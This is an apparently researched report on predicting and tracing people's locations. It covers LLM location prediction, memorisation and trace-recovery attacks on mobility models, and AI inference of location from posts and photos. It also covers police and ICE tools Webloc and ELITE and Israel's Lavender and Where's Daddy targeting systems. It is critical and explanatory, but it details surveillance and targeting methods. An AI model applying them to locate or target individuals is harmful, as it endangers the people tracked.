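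Someone who shares nothing can therefore expect friends' data to reveal roughly which part of the country they live in. That data is likely to reveal their daily movements only if close friends constantly share exact locations. If Ana deleted all her accounts but her two running friends kept posting from the lake, their posts would still suggest where she is on Sunday mornings but reveal very little about her nights at the hospital.

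### Which personal details help a language model

Language models can also predict where a person will go next from a text record of their past movements, and they can take other personal details as input. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (Wang, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those details help, using a week of app location data from Shenzhen, China, linked to each person's age group, gender, occupation and income level.

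A language model had to predict where each of 1,000 people would next stop for at least ten minutes after 2 pm on a Monday, choosing from a list of 100 possible places. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time. The model was right 5.6% of the time when it had only the person's movements from earlier that day, and 18.5% of the time when it also had their movements from the previous six days.

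Adding the four demographic details changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +0.5 percentage points, depending on how much history the model had. None of these differences was statistically significant. The details did not help even when the model's only other input was the person's location at 2 pm, although accuracy was then so low (about 2.5%) that a small benefit would be hard to detect.

When the researchers gave the model another person's demographic details, its accuracy fell from 20.4% to 15.0% in a group of 800 people. The model was therefore using the details, even though adding the correct ones to a person's history did not measurably improve its predictions. Cuttone and colleagues had found something similar with a simpler model, which predicted the next place about as well from the current place and the hour of the week as from a longer list that included calls, texts and nearby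 Bluetooth devices.

The language model did not predict particularly well in this test. A simple rule that ranked places by how often and how recently the person had visited them was right 33.0% of the time. The test's design was partly responsible for the model's poor result. The 99 wrong answers were the places closest to the person, so the right answer was often the farthest on the list, and always picking the farthest place would have scored about 62%. When the researchers instead used popular places from across the city as the wrong answers, the model scored 64% and the simple rule 44% in a group of 300. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how accurate a language model would be in practice. The comparison with and without demographic details is more reliable because both versions used the same lists, but the researchers made it only with nearby places as the wrong answers.

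People's movements can reveal some demographic details even when those details are left out. Wang and colleagues trained a separate program to guess these details from 18 features of people's movements, such as how far they travelled and how often they returned to the same places. Given one person with above-median income and one with below-median income, the program would rank them correctly about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. For gender, age and type of job, the figure was only 55% to 56%. The income guesses are not accurate enough to determine any one person's income, but a company could use them to sort a large database into likely richer and poorer people.

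Without a movement history, language models have to rely on general assumptions about places and people. In *Do LLMs Know Your Neighborhood?*, Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2026) asked several models to classify American neighbourhoods as low, medium or high on measures such as how far residents travel. The best language model was right 43.5% of the time, compared with 58.0% for conventional models trained on local data.

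### Models that memorise their training data

A company that trains a prediction model on location traces might delete the traces afterwards, or share the model but not the traces. Either step protects people only if the model has learned general habits and not the movements of particular individuals. Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) describe their study, *Secrets Everywhere*, as the first systematic audit of this problem. They tested seven versions of prediction models, from a Markov chain to neural networks, on data from Shanghai, Shenzhen and a Japanese city.

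The audit compared each three-day trace used in training with similar traces left out of training. Two similar traces might come from commuters who travel the same distance at the same times in different parts of the city. A model that has learned only general habits should assign both traces about the same probability. If it assigns a much higher probability to the one from its training data, it has probably memorised something specific to that trace.

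If a model had no preference for its training traces, about 10% of them would rank in the top tenth of their comparison groups. For one simple neural network, the share was 22% in Shanghai, 67% in Shenzhen and 89% in Japan. The small training sets may explain part of this. The team trained each model on only 2,000 traces, while the Japanese data covered about 30,800 map squares. Many of the comparison traces must have included places that rarely or never appeared in the training data, so the model would rate them as unlikely even if it had not memorised anyone's routine. A model trained on far more people might show a weaker preference.

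People with regular lives were generally the most exposed. In Shenzhen, the network was most strongly biased towards the traces of people who stayed in one place for long periods and kept returning to the same few locations. These habits also make a person easy to predict. Small models were no safer. One of the smallest neural networks showed some of the strongest signs of memorisation and was also the least accurate.

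Kouam and colleagues also tested whether an attacker who could only ask a model for predictions could recover a trace from it. In one test, the attacker knew the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of a three-day trace and tried to reconstruct the rest. In another, the attacker knew a person's home and tried to find their workplace. In the Shanghai data, traces that the model had memorised more strongly took fewer attempts to recover, but the link was weaker in other data. They did not test language models like the one in the Shenzhen experiment, which receive a person's history with each question and have not been trained on the traces.

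Deleting the original data is therefore not enough to make a prediction model safe to share. The developer would need to test it for memorisation first, and could add noise during training to reduce the risk.

### Locations in posts and photographs

People also reveal where they are through what they write and photograph. Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer details such as location, income and sex from short public texts. Thees and colleagues report that the models' first guess was right up to 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators and 240 times as fast. The 85% is the share of correct guesses across several kinds of personal detail, not only location, so it can't be compared directly with the 72-kilometre error in the Twitter study, which measures distance.

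According to Thees and colleagues, Luo and colleagues showed that AI models able to reason about images could work out locations from photographs such as selfies on social media. Thees and colleagues warn that such pictures may expose a home address or a favourite leisure spot.

A single post or photograph shows where someone was at one moment, which is of little use for prediction unless they go back. But several pictures from the same café on different Saturdays form a short location trace, which someone could use to guess where the person will be next Saturday. Someone else may have posted the pictures, so this can also affect people without accounts.

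### Rare trips, changed routines and exact times

Models that choose among a person's past places can't predict a place the person has never been to, and such visits are common. In the Danish study, 20% to 25% of stops were at new places. The students went to about four new places a week, and about 70% of the places they visited appeared in their records only once. In Shenzhen, 45% of destinations did not appear in the person's week of records, and the language model picked the right destination in only 0.4% of those cases, worse than random guessing.

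Cuttone and colleagues also tried to predict whether a person's next stop would be somewhere new, without predicting where. Their best model identified about 65% of such visits, but seven in ten of its predictions of a new place were wrong. One-off trips, such as a visit to a specialist clinic, can be among the most private in a location record. The record may reveal them afterwards, but these models could hardly have predicted them.

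Old records also become misleading when a routine changes. One student in the Danish data moved to a new home partway through, and their weekly pattern changed too. A model needs time to learn a new routine, and until then it will keep predicting the old one. However, large disruptions do not necessarily make people unpredictable. Cuttone and colleagues cite a study of Haiti after the 2010 earthquake in which the upper limit on prediction accuracy was still 85%. This suggests that people still moved in regular patterns after the earthquake, though it does not show that earlier records would have predicted those patterns.

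The models are also weak at predicting exact times. Ikanovic and Mollgaard separate where a person will go next from how long they will stay where they are, and their 71.1% ceiling applies only to the first. The Shenzhen test counted a prediction as correct if the place was right, regardless of when the person set out. Song and colleagues worked in whole hours, and even at that resolution people were least regular around lunchtime and in the early evening. A model may correctly predict that Ana will go from the hospital to her flat, but not when she will leave.

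Cuttone and colleagues suggest that better predictions may require other sources, such as calendars, class schedules, email and social media. These can reveal plans that don't follow from past behaviour. If the running club moves next Sunday's meeting to a forest where Ana has never been, a prediction based on her location trace will still place her at the lake, but anyone can read the new meeting point on the club's public page.

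## How police and immigration agencies find people with Webloc and ELITE

Police forces can buy software that helps them find people through their data. Webloc, from the American company Penlink, uses records from apps and digital advertising to map the movements of phones. ELITE, which the data-analysis company Palantir made for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), maps people whom ICE might deport and the addresses where they probably live. ICE uses both tools. Its criminal-investigations branch has licences for Webloc, and one of its deportation officers has described ELITE in court.

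### A phone tracker sold with a social-media monitor

Former members of Israeli special forces and intelligence units founded Cobwebs Technologies in 2015, and the company introduced Webloc in 2020. An American investment firm bought Cobwebs in 2023 and merged it with Penlink, whose older software helps police wiretap phones and social-media accounts under warrants. Penlink sells Webloc as a separately licensed add-on to Tangles, a social-media system that Cobwebs also developed.

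Tangles users can search for a person's accounts by name, email address, phone number or username. The software's sources include Facebook and Telegram groups, the dating app Tinder and the payment service Venmo, according to manuals and procurement records that Citizen Lab reviewed. Citizen Lab could not establish whether Tangles also contains personal data bought from brokers.

Cobwebs evidently expected some customers to watch political activists. Its 2020 training manual used Black Lives Matter groups, protesters and a journalist as example targets, and a 2022 manual explained how to target the January 6th protesters. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, used Tangles in 2020 to compile dossiers on Black Lives Matter protesters in Portland, according to an internal DHS report.

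### What a Webloc user sees

The most detailed account of Webloc is a proposal that EyeTech Solutions, a Mexican reseller, wrote for El Salvador's National Civil Police in February 2021. A user can follow one advertising ID through its past records, draw a geofence and list the devices inside it, or list devices that were in two different areas during a set period. Users can also get an alert when a device they are monitoring appears somewhere new. In one screenshot, a search of areas in Italy and Romania returned 1,433 location records, and Webloc picked out two devices that appeared in both countries. In another, apps on the phone of a man in Abu Dhabi sent 81 GPS positions in five days.

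Webloc's records contain advertising IDs rather than names, but EyeTech said the software's purpose was to identify the people using the devices. A heat map shows where a device usually is during the day and at night, which suggests where its user works and lives. EyeTech also pointed out that Wi-Fi network names can contain a surname, and suggested sending "ground forces" to places associated with a suspect.

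Krumm's programs and the Swiss AI agents attempted this same step from coordinates to a name. It should be easier for the police, who can check records that are closed to the public and send someone to watch a building when the data leads to a block of flats.

Citizen Lab's description is based mainly on documents from 2021 to 2023. A Penlink brochure in Portuguese, apparently from 2025, confirms the basic functions in less detail. Newer figures come from a Bloomberg investigation published in November 2026. Its reporters saw Penlink's training material and presentations and spoke to seven current and former employees. Meineck (2026) summarises the findings for German readers in *Bundespolizei soll Online-Werbung für Überwachung nutzen*.

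| Feature | Documents from 2021 to 2023 | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Devices covered | Up to 500 million (2021) | Hundreds of millions |
| Length of history | Three years (2023) | 12 months |
| Updates | Every 4 to 24 hours (2021) | Every hour |
| Inferred home and workplace | Yes (2021) | Brochure offers "lifestyle pattern resolution" |
| Age, gender and interests | Yes (2021) | Brochure offers "demographic insights"; Penlink denies holding such data |

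The history may be shorter because Penlink has shortened it since 2023, or because it sells different periods to different customers. The figure of 500 million comes from a reseller that was trying to win a contract, and it counts every device that Webloc recorded at least once in a month. A device that appears only once a month shows no pattern of life, so the number of people a user could follow must be smaller. Citizen Lab could not assess how many devices Webloc covers today or how accurate its records are. The sources of the data have almost certainly changed since 2021, because brokers who supply surveillance companies keep losing access to apps.

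Day-old location records can help reconstruct a crime, but officers who want to intercept someone need to know where that person is now. Hourly updates help with this only if the person's phone sent a location during that hour, which depends on its apps and how the owner uses them.

### Confirmed customers

Citizen Lab identified Webloc customers in three countries from contracts, other public records, leaked documents and earlier journalism. The years below are when it considers each agency to have been a customer, though several may have used the software for longer.

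| Customer | Years | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Hungarian domestic intelligence | Since 2022 | Six new Webloc licences in March 2026 |
| El Salvador's National Civil Police | 2021–2022 | Part of a $680,000 contract |
| ICE | 2025–2026 | Up to $2.3 million, including Tangles |
| US Office of Naval Intelligence | 2021–2022 | Annual licences |
| US Army Space and Missile Defense Command | 2022–2023 | Bought through a defence contractor |
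| US Bureau of Indian Affairs Police | 2023–2025 | Contract describes Webloc without naming it |
| West Virginia Department of Homeland Security | 2021–2025 | Contract could run to June 2027 |
| Texas Department of Public Safety | 2021–2022 | Later Tangles contract runs to 2029 |
| Los Angeles police | 2022–2023 | One-year contract in 2022 |
| Dallas police | 2025 | Three-year agreement for Cobwebs software |
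| Baltimore County police | 2022–2024 | Contract could run to 2027 |
| Tucson police | 2023 | No access under its later contract |
| Durham police, North Carolina | 2024–2025 | Three-year contract |
| Elk Grove police, California | 2023–2025 | Five-year contract |
| District attorneys of Queens and the Bronx, New York | 2023–2025 | One-year licences |
| Pinal County sheriff, Arizona | 2022–2023 | About $90,000, including Tangles |

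The Hungarian finding was the first confirmation that a European government had used ad-based surveillance. It came from the journalist Szabolcs Panyi, who relied on documents and anonymous sources. Citizen Lab checked some of the documents. People with knowledge of Hungarian intelligence told Panyi they feared the agencies could use the Cobwebs products against journalists and opposition politicians, since no court oversees the agencies' data collection. Citizen Lab does not document any such use.

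More agencies have been linked to Webloc since April. Meineck (2026), in *Regierung in Österreich will Menschen mit illegalen Daten orten können*, found a public procurement record showing that Austria's interior ministry had renewed a two-year licence for a package that includes Webloc, for about €1.85 million. The ministry said it could not comment on particular software and used such products only as the law allows. Bloomberg then named agencies in eight more countries. *Security Agencies Worldwide Found to Use Ad-Based Surveillance System* (Mackay, 2026) lists the countries as the UK, the Netherlands, Germany, Mexico, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Israel. In Germany the agency is apparently the federal police. The German interior ministry refused to confirm or deny this, saying an answer would reveal how its agencies work.

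Webloc's buyers may include companies as well as governments. Meineck reported in *Gefährliches Überwachungs-Werkzeug breitet sich aus* (August 2026) that Webloc had apparently been offered to the luxury-goods group LVMH.

### What 96 requests for information produced

Citizen Lab also sent 96 freedom-of-information requests to public bodies in 14 European countries and to six EU bodies. No agency confirmed that it used Webloc. The Polish national police, four Danish government departments and three Swedish bodies said they had not bought it. The Swedish Police Authority, the Dutch defence ministry, the Austrian interior ministry and Romania's immigration inspectorate refused to answer. No public body in Greece, Belgium, Italy, France or Bulgaria replied.

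All 44 British police forces that received a request replied. Five held no information about Webloc, and 39 would neither confirm nor deny whether they held any. One of the 39, Gwent Police, had first confirmed that it held relevant information and was considering whether to release it. Of the six EU bodies, only the police agency Europol had documents about Tangles and Webloc, and it would not disclose even their titles.

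Immigration officials at the British Home Office said they did not have products from five competing companies, but would neither confirm nor deny having Webloc. Citizen Lab takes this as a sign that the Home Office has had access to Webloc. This is reasonable, because an agency that wanted to keep all its methods secret would have refused all six questions. The 39 police refusals are weaker evidence than 39 independent refusals would be, because a central unit of the National Police Chiefs' Council had given forces a standard answer. They may reflect one decision about secrecy rather than 39 separate purchases.

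Later reports have partly supported Citizen Lab's suspicions. Austria, which had refused to answer, turned out to be a customer, and Bloomberg's list includes the Netherlands and the UK. The reports show only that some agency in the UK uses Webloc, so they don't settle whether any particular British police force does.

### From cigarette thefts to immigration checks

Police in Tucson, Arizona, bought Tangles and Webloc with money from a state border-security fund to investigate sex trafficking, but soon found other uses. To investigate a series of burglaries in which thieves stole thousands of dollars' worth of cigarettes, officers looked for phones that had been near the scenes. The devices had returned to the same apartment address after each burglary. The searches also led officers to the bar where a suspect worked and to his former girlfriend. Tucson police also used the system to monitor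 protests during visits by presidential and vice-presidential candidates.

This kind of search suits a series of crimes, because each additional place and time rules out more phones. After a single burglary, there is much less data to distinguish the burglar's phone from the neighbours' phones.

Sheriff Roy Boyd of Goliad County, Texas, told the *Texas Observer* about a search for the driver of a vehicle that officers suspected of carrying undocumented immigrants. An analyst used Webloc to find six phones that had been at both an immigration checkpoint and a shop named on a receipt. Boyd did not say whether any of the six led to an arrest. Citizen Lab found no record that the county had bought Webloc itself, so the analyst may have used another agency's licence.

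Police use of Webloc is hard to establish. Los Angeles police queried the Cobwebs system 136 times in 2022 and 1,319 times in 2023, but those figures include Tangles. Dallas police said that few people in the department used Webloc. The director of the ATF, the US firearms agency, told Congress that the agency had not used the system in a criminal case because it had no policies for doing so. His office later acknowledged more than 340 searches, more than 222 of them tied to active case numbers, according to SC Media's *ATF cancels contract for ad-surveillance technology after privacy concerns* (2026). The two statements may be compatible, because a search tied to an active case doesn't necessarily produce evidence that reaches a court, but the first gave a poor idea of how much the agency had searched.

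Defendants may never learn that police used such a tool. The *Texas Observer* contacted 80 public defender offices and a network of more than 60 immigration attorneys, and none could point to a court record that mentioned Tangles. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, concluded that either the software was a waste of public money or the police were hiding it from the courts. A third possibility is that officers use it only for early leads and then build the case on other evidence. The software could then be useful without appearing in court records, but judges would have no occasion to examine it.

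ICE has bought phone-location data since at least 2019. In 2023, an internal DHS report found that ICE and two other agencies had broken federal law in buying and using it, partly because they had not followed their own privacy policies. ICE said it had stopped using such data late that year, then bought the current Webloc licences in September 2025. In March 2026, 72 members of Congress called for an investigation into warrantless purchases of location data. Whether the law requires a warrant for data that is for sale is still disputed.

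### Penlink's reply

Citizen Lab sent Penlink a summary of its findings before publication and published the company's response. Penlink wrote that it gets location data from providers who obtain users' consent through SDKs and remove sensitive locations, in line with FTC requirements. Elsewhere it has listed hospitals, schools and religious institutions as examples of sensitive locations. The company said Webloc contains only location data tied to device identifiers, some of it precise and some not. It denied that Webloc includes age, gender, parenthood, interest categories or websites visited. It wrote that customers use its products to find kidnapped children, combat human and drug trafficking, and identify possible terror threats.

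Penlink also objected to the report as a whole, writing that the findings appeared to rest on inaccurate information or a misunderstanding and included practices it had not engaged in since acquiring Cobwebs. It complained that Citizen Lab had named companies and products that no longer exist, listed countries where Penlink does no business and described products incorrectly, but Penlink gave no specific examples. It added that it complies with US state privacy laws and follows standards for due diligence and responsible use.

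Citizen Lab could not verify Penlink's claims about consent, filtering or demographic data. The claim about consent is the least convincing. In a case against another broker that sold location data to government agencies, the FTC determined that people had not really consented, despite the broker's claim that they had. A person who lets a weather app use their location has probably not considered that the police might use it too. European law sets a high standard for informed consent, and Penlink's answer did not address the law outside the United States.

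The denial about demographic data is plausible for the current product. The lists of ages and interests date from 2021, before Penlink owned Webloc. The "demographic insights" in the 2025 brochure might be guesses based on where people go, so the brochure and the denial could both be accurate. But even without demographic labels, a user may be able to infer someone's religion or health from a detailed enough location trace.

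Filtering out sensitive places would hide only visits to those places. If Webloc's suppliers removed every hospital, Ana's trace would no longer show her three nights a week at work, but it would still show her apartment block and her Sunday runs. The regular gaps might also suggest that she works shifts. The filter wouldn't protect someone whom the police want to find at home.

Penlink's examples of serious crimes may well be accurate, but they don't show how often customers use Webloc for such cases and how often for minor ones, such as cigarette theft. Penlink did not answer when Citizen Lab (2026) asked, in its letter of 3 April, which organisations use Webloc and in which countries, how many devices it covers, how far back its records go, and what legal basis Penlink has for handling Europeans' data.

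### ELITE: a map of people to deport

ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement) shows people whom ICE might deport on a map. For each person, it provides a dossier and a "confidence score" for their current address. The tool came to public attention in January 2026 through *'ELITE'*, an article that the American technology news outlet 404 Media based on internal ICE material, procurement records and sworn testimony.

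The addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), among other sources. According to a leaked user guide, covered in 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*, the score is based on data from HHS and other government agencies. HHS includes the agency that runs Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. People who enrol in a health programme have good reason to give a correct address and keep it current, so these records are probably more useful to ICE than, say, an old visa form.

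The clearest account of how officers use ELITE comes from a deportation officer's testimony in an Oregon court case about an immigration raid in Woodburn. Court records identify the officer, who worked in ICE's Fugitive Operations Unit, only as JB. According to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*, which cites a transcript the outlet bought, JB compared the tool to Google Maps and said ICE uses it to see how densely people are concentrated in a place. If a house had a single pin and a 10 percent likelihood that the person lived there, JB said, "you're not going to go there," and officers would choose a denser area instead.

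The testimony is valuable because JB gave it under oath and had used the tool's results. But it is one officer's account, and other units may work differently. Just Futures Law, an immigrant rights group, asked ICE for records about its Palantir tools, then sued ICE and DHS to obtain them. It wants the contracts, training material, and communications between ICE and Palantir.

### What an address score tells an officer

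JB described the score as the likelihood that a person lives at an address. If that is right and the scores are well calibrated, about nine in ten addresses with a score of 90 percent should be correct. ICE could check this by comparing old scores with what officers found when they visited. Without such a check, a higher score may mean only that one address is more likely to be correct than another.

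The scores can also be added up across an area. If n people have pins there and their scores, written as fractions, are p₁ to pₙ, then

expected number of people = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Suppose a street has 30 pins at different addresses, each with a score of 30 percent, and a house elsewhere has one pin with a score of 90 percent. Officers could expect nine of the mapped people to live on the street and 0.9 at the house. The street is the better choice for an agency that wants to detain as many people as possible. Yet 21 of the 30 addresses would probably belong to someone else by now, so officers at any one door on the street are more likely to have the wrong address than the right one.

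An area can therefore look promising even when every address in it is doubtful. If 2,000 people live on and around that street, the nine make up less than half a percent of them. The density of pins is a reason to go to the area, but it is almost no evidence about any particular person an officer meets there.

Scores that share a source can also mislead, because five pins on one house look like more evidence than one even if they all depend on a single old form. Suppose five members of a family gave the same address on one health-insurance form, and each has a score of 10%. Families usually move together, so the chance of finding at least one of them there is near 10%. If they moved independently, it would be about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵).

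Even an accurate score covers only where someone lives. An officer cannot tell from it whether the person is at home, who will open the door, or whether the immigration record in the dossier is correct. If a previous tenant of Ana's flat were on the map, that person's pin could still mark her address. Officers also cannot tell from a score of 90 percent whether they have legal grounds to enter a home or arrest anyone inside it.

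### The fight over health records

In the summer of 2025, EFF asked a federal judge to stop the government from using Medicaid data to identify and deport immigrants. It argues that agencies need personal data to provide services and collect taxes, but that the danger begins when the government pools this data and uses it for unrelated purposes. More than 20 states sued over the arrangement between ICE and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency within HHS that runs Medicaid.

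*ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria allowed CMS to give ICE only certain details from those states about immigrants without lawful status, including home addresses, dates of birth and immigration status. The following month, Medicaid officials improperly shared data about millions of people. Chhabria temporarily stopped the transfers for immigration enforcement in late May, after the government admitted the mistake.

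The states revealed in a court filing in July that ICE had already passed the improperly shared data to Palantir. Palantir operates ELITE, but this does not prove that the data reached ELITE's map. A limit on sharing is hard to enforce once the data has been shared, because an order that stops CMS from sending more records does not remove the copies that ICE and its contractor already hold. Someone has to find those copies and separate the permitted records from the rest.

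The limits on which Medicaid records ICE may use are uncertain. According to Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*, the judge ordered 22 states and the administration to agree on the scope of his injunction. He was unsure how it should apply to people in Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, a programme that temporarily protects from deportation some immigrants who came to the United States as children.

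### Advertising data and government records

Webloc and ELITE both reuse data in ways that the people it describes are unlikely to have expected. Webloc shows a phone's movements in detail, but its users have to work out whose phone it is and may attribute the movements to the wrong person. ELITE users start with names and have to find current addresses, so they are more likely to have the right name but an address that the person has left.

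The tools also expose different people. Webloc can include anyone whose apps send out location data, regardless of their immigration status or whether the police have any reason to suspect them. ELITE maps possible deportation targets, although a raid on a dense area can affect everyone who lives there. People can reduce their exposure to Webloc, though imperfectly, by refusing apps access to their location. Someone who needs Medicaid can hardly enrol without giving an address, so avoiding ELITE's use of Medicaid records could mean giving up medical care.

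This difference may also explain why the dispute over health records reached a judge more easily. The states knew that their residents' data had gone to ICE, and they had lawyers and a clear opponent. A phone's owner usually doesn't know which app supplied a record, which broker sold it or whether any agency looked at it.

Commercial data and government records are becoming harder to separate. *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) describes new records indicating that ICE will pay LexisNexis, which sells large amounts of personal data to police, for data to feed into a Palantir system. It is unclear whether that system is ELITE.

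Penlink may soon provide ICE with a broader system. In October 2026, DHS announced that it planned to award the company a no-bid contract for up to five years. *Homeland Security eyes no-bid deal for AI-assisted search* (Wriston and Barragán, 2026) describes a single platform, separate from Webloc, for live wiretaps, call and location records, email, financial records and social-media data. ICE's criminal investigators would be able to ask an AI assistant about all of this data in plain English.

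## Lavender and Where's Daddy in the Gaza war

Israel's military has reportedly used two data tools to choose people in Gaza and then bomb them at home. Lavender scored residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Where's Daddy alerted officers when the phone of someone marked as a target reached a particular place, often the family home. The main public account of both tools is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with its Israeli sister publication Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The war followed the attack of 7 October 2023, when militants led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240.

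### Choosing a person, then finding the home

According to the officers, Lavender ran a profile search on mass-surveillance data covering most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated nearly all of them from 1 to 100. The military set a threshold, and anyone rated above it became a potential target.

Nobody has published the list of features that raised a person's score. The closest thing is a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who headed Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, when the war began. The book describes a very similar "target machine" and gives examples of suspicious features, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses frequently. People who flee bombing also change phones and addresses, so those two features probably become less informative once a war starts.

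Where's Daddy was used on people who had already been marked. The officers said the military's surveillance systems linked each person to a family house, and that tracking programs then followed thousands of people at once and sent an alert when one of them came home. One officer said he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. The alerts were supposed to show that a person was home at that moment, whereas ELITE's address scores estimate where someone lives.

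Lavender and Where's Daddy can fail separately. A strike can hit a civilian's home because Lavender scored that person wrongly, or a militant's home while the militant is elsewhere because Where's Daddy sent a wrong alert. A third tool, the Gospel, listed buildings instead of people.

### Six officers and the military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes much of what the officers said. Its fullest response is a statement to the *Guardian*, which had early access to the investigation. The IDF also sent comments to +972.

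| Subject | Officers' claims | Military's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender was | The main source of junior targets in the first weeks | A database for cross-referencing intelligence |
| People marked | Up to 37,000 | No list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack |
| Human review | About 20 seconds, to check that the target was a man | An analyst must examine each target independently |
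| Wrongly marked | About 10% | No figure |
| Civilian deaths allowed per junior target | Up to 15 or 20 | A separate assessment for each strike |

The figure of 37,000 is the peak number of people marked, not the number attacked. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said the number changed constantly with the threshold. On days without enough targets, officers lowered the threshold and attacked people with lower scores.

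B. also gave the figure of 20 seconds. Officers assumed that any woman on the list was a mistake because the armed groups had no women in their military wings, so they listened for a male voice and moved on. This check could not catch a civilian man whom Lavender had wrongly marked.

The officers had direct experience, and some defended the system, which makes it less likely that they invented its faults. But their accounts differ on timing. Several said that the military approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Another said that the mass bombing of junior suspects happened only in the first week or two. The large numbers might apply only to a short period, or practices might have varied between units.

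The military called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. That denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture in which the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. The lecturer said the unit ranked the results and chose a threshold, though people made the final decisions.

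The rest of the military's answer and the officers' claims could both be true, because the military described what its directives require and the officers described what they did under pressure. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully check the reported claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

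Human Rights Watch checked what it could using public statements, interviews and material that the military had published. It confirmed that the military uses a tool that works as Where's Daddy reportedly does, but confirmed no further technical details. It believes that the tool in the 2023 lecture was either Lavender or another one built on the same technology. It could not establish when and where the military used these tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence. Its findings support the general description of the two tools, but not the figures of 37,000 people, 20 seconds or 10%.

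### Learning from one list of names

Most programs that sort things into two groups learn from examples of both. A spam filter, for instance, learns from messages people have marked as spam and messages they have kept. An army has a list of people it believes are militants but no comparable list of people it has confirmed are not. The lecture described a method for this situation, called positive-unlabelled learning. The people on the list are the "positive" examples. Everyone else is unlabelled, a mixture of civilians and militants the army hasn't found.

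One common version works in two steps. The program first learns which features distinguish listed people from unlisted ones, and uses them to estimate the chance that someone with a given set of features is on the list. It then adjusts for the members who are missing from the list:

P(member) = P(listed) / c

where P(listed) is the estimated chance that a person with those features is on the list, P(member) is the chance that the person belongs to the group, and c is the share of all members who are on the list. Suppose someone's features give a 30% chance of being listed. If the list contains half of all members, the chance of membership is 60%. If it contains three-quarters of them, the chance is only 40%. The army does not know how many members it has missed, so it has to estimate c.

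The formula also assumes that the list is a random sample of the members. The list used in Gaza can't have been, since B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. A program trained on such a list learns what the militants already known to Israeli intelligence have in common. Junior members may look quite different in the data, and some civilians may resemble the known militants.

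The officers said Lavender wrongly marked some civilians because their communication patterns resembled a militant's. These civilians included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people using a phone that had once belonged to an operative. Some residents had the same name and nickname as an operative.

Errors in the list make this worse. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. The program would treat a rescue worker's calls as a sign of membership, and marking other rescue workers would count as success.

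The training data also can't show how often the program marks civilians, because it contains no confirmed civilians. When an unlisted person gets a high score, the program may have found a hidden member or made a mistake, and someone has to investigate to find out which. Human Rights Watch concludes that the method involves a great deal of guesswork and is not adequate for identifying lawful military targets. The method is useful in biology for choosing which genes to study next, where a wrong choice wastes only an experiment.

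### How a fairly accurate score marks the wrong people

When few people in a population belong to an armed group, even a program that seems fairly accurate can mark more non-members than members. Suppose a territory has a million adults, of whom 20,000, or 2%, belong to the group. A program that marks 90% of the members and wrongly marks 5% of everyone else would mark 18,000 members and 49,000 of the other 980,000 adults. Only 27% of the 67,000 people it marked would be members.

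| Non-members wrongly marked | Members marked | Non-members marked | Share of marked people who are members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% |
| 1% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| 0.2% | 18,000 | 1,960 | 90% |

To be right about nine in ten of the people it marks, the program can mark no more than about one in 500 non-members. Even at that rate, the list would include 1,960 non-members.

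Lowering the threshold adds people who are much less likely to be members than those already on the list. If officers start from the last row and lower the threshold until the program marks 95% of members and 2% of non-members, they add 1,000 members and 17,640 non-members, so only about one in 19 of the people added is a member.

The officers' figure of 10% errors came from a manual check of several hundred marked people, which the military carried out before approving wider use of the lists. A sample of that size can give a reasonable estimate of the error rate for one list at one threshold. It does not measure errors among the people officers added later by lowering the threshold. B. said that at such times the lists included many police officers and civil defence workers.

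The result also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. According to +972 Magazine, the checkers found that 90% of the people in the sample were affiliated with Hamas. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a police clerk could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. If the checkers counted such people as correct, the share of civilians was higher than 10%.

Even if the 10% error rate is accurate, it would mean that 3,700 of the 37,000 people were misidentified. An analysis from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy West Point, likewise concludes that the Israeli military may have misidentified thousands of civilians as members of Hamas.

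### A phone at home and a person at home

Officers who bomb a house because of a phone alert assume that the phone belongs to the marked person, and that this person is carrying it and will still be in the house when the bomb lands. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else. The military would then bomb whoever had the phone, at home with his family.

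Phone data is a much less reliable record of its owner's movements in a war, because people lose phones, share them, and switch numbers when a network fails. Human Rights Watch concludes that phone location data isn't accurate enough to establish that a specific person is in a given place at a given time. It also says that neither cell towers nor a phone's satellite positioning is accurate enough on its own for a precision attack. Imprecise positioning matters less when the target is a detached family home than when it is moving, because the errors average out over many nights.

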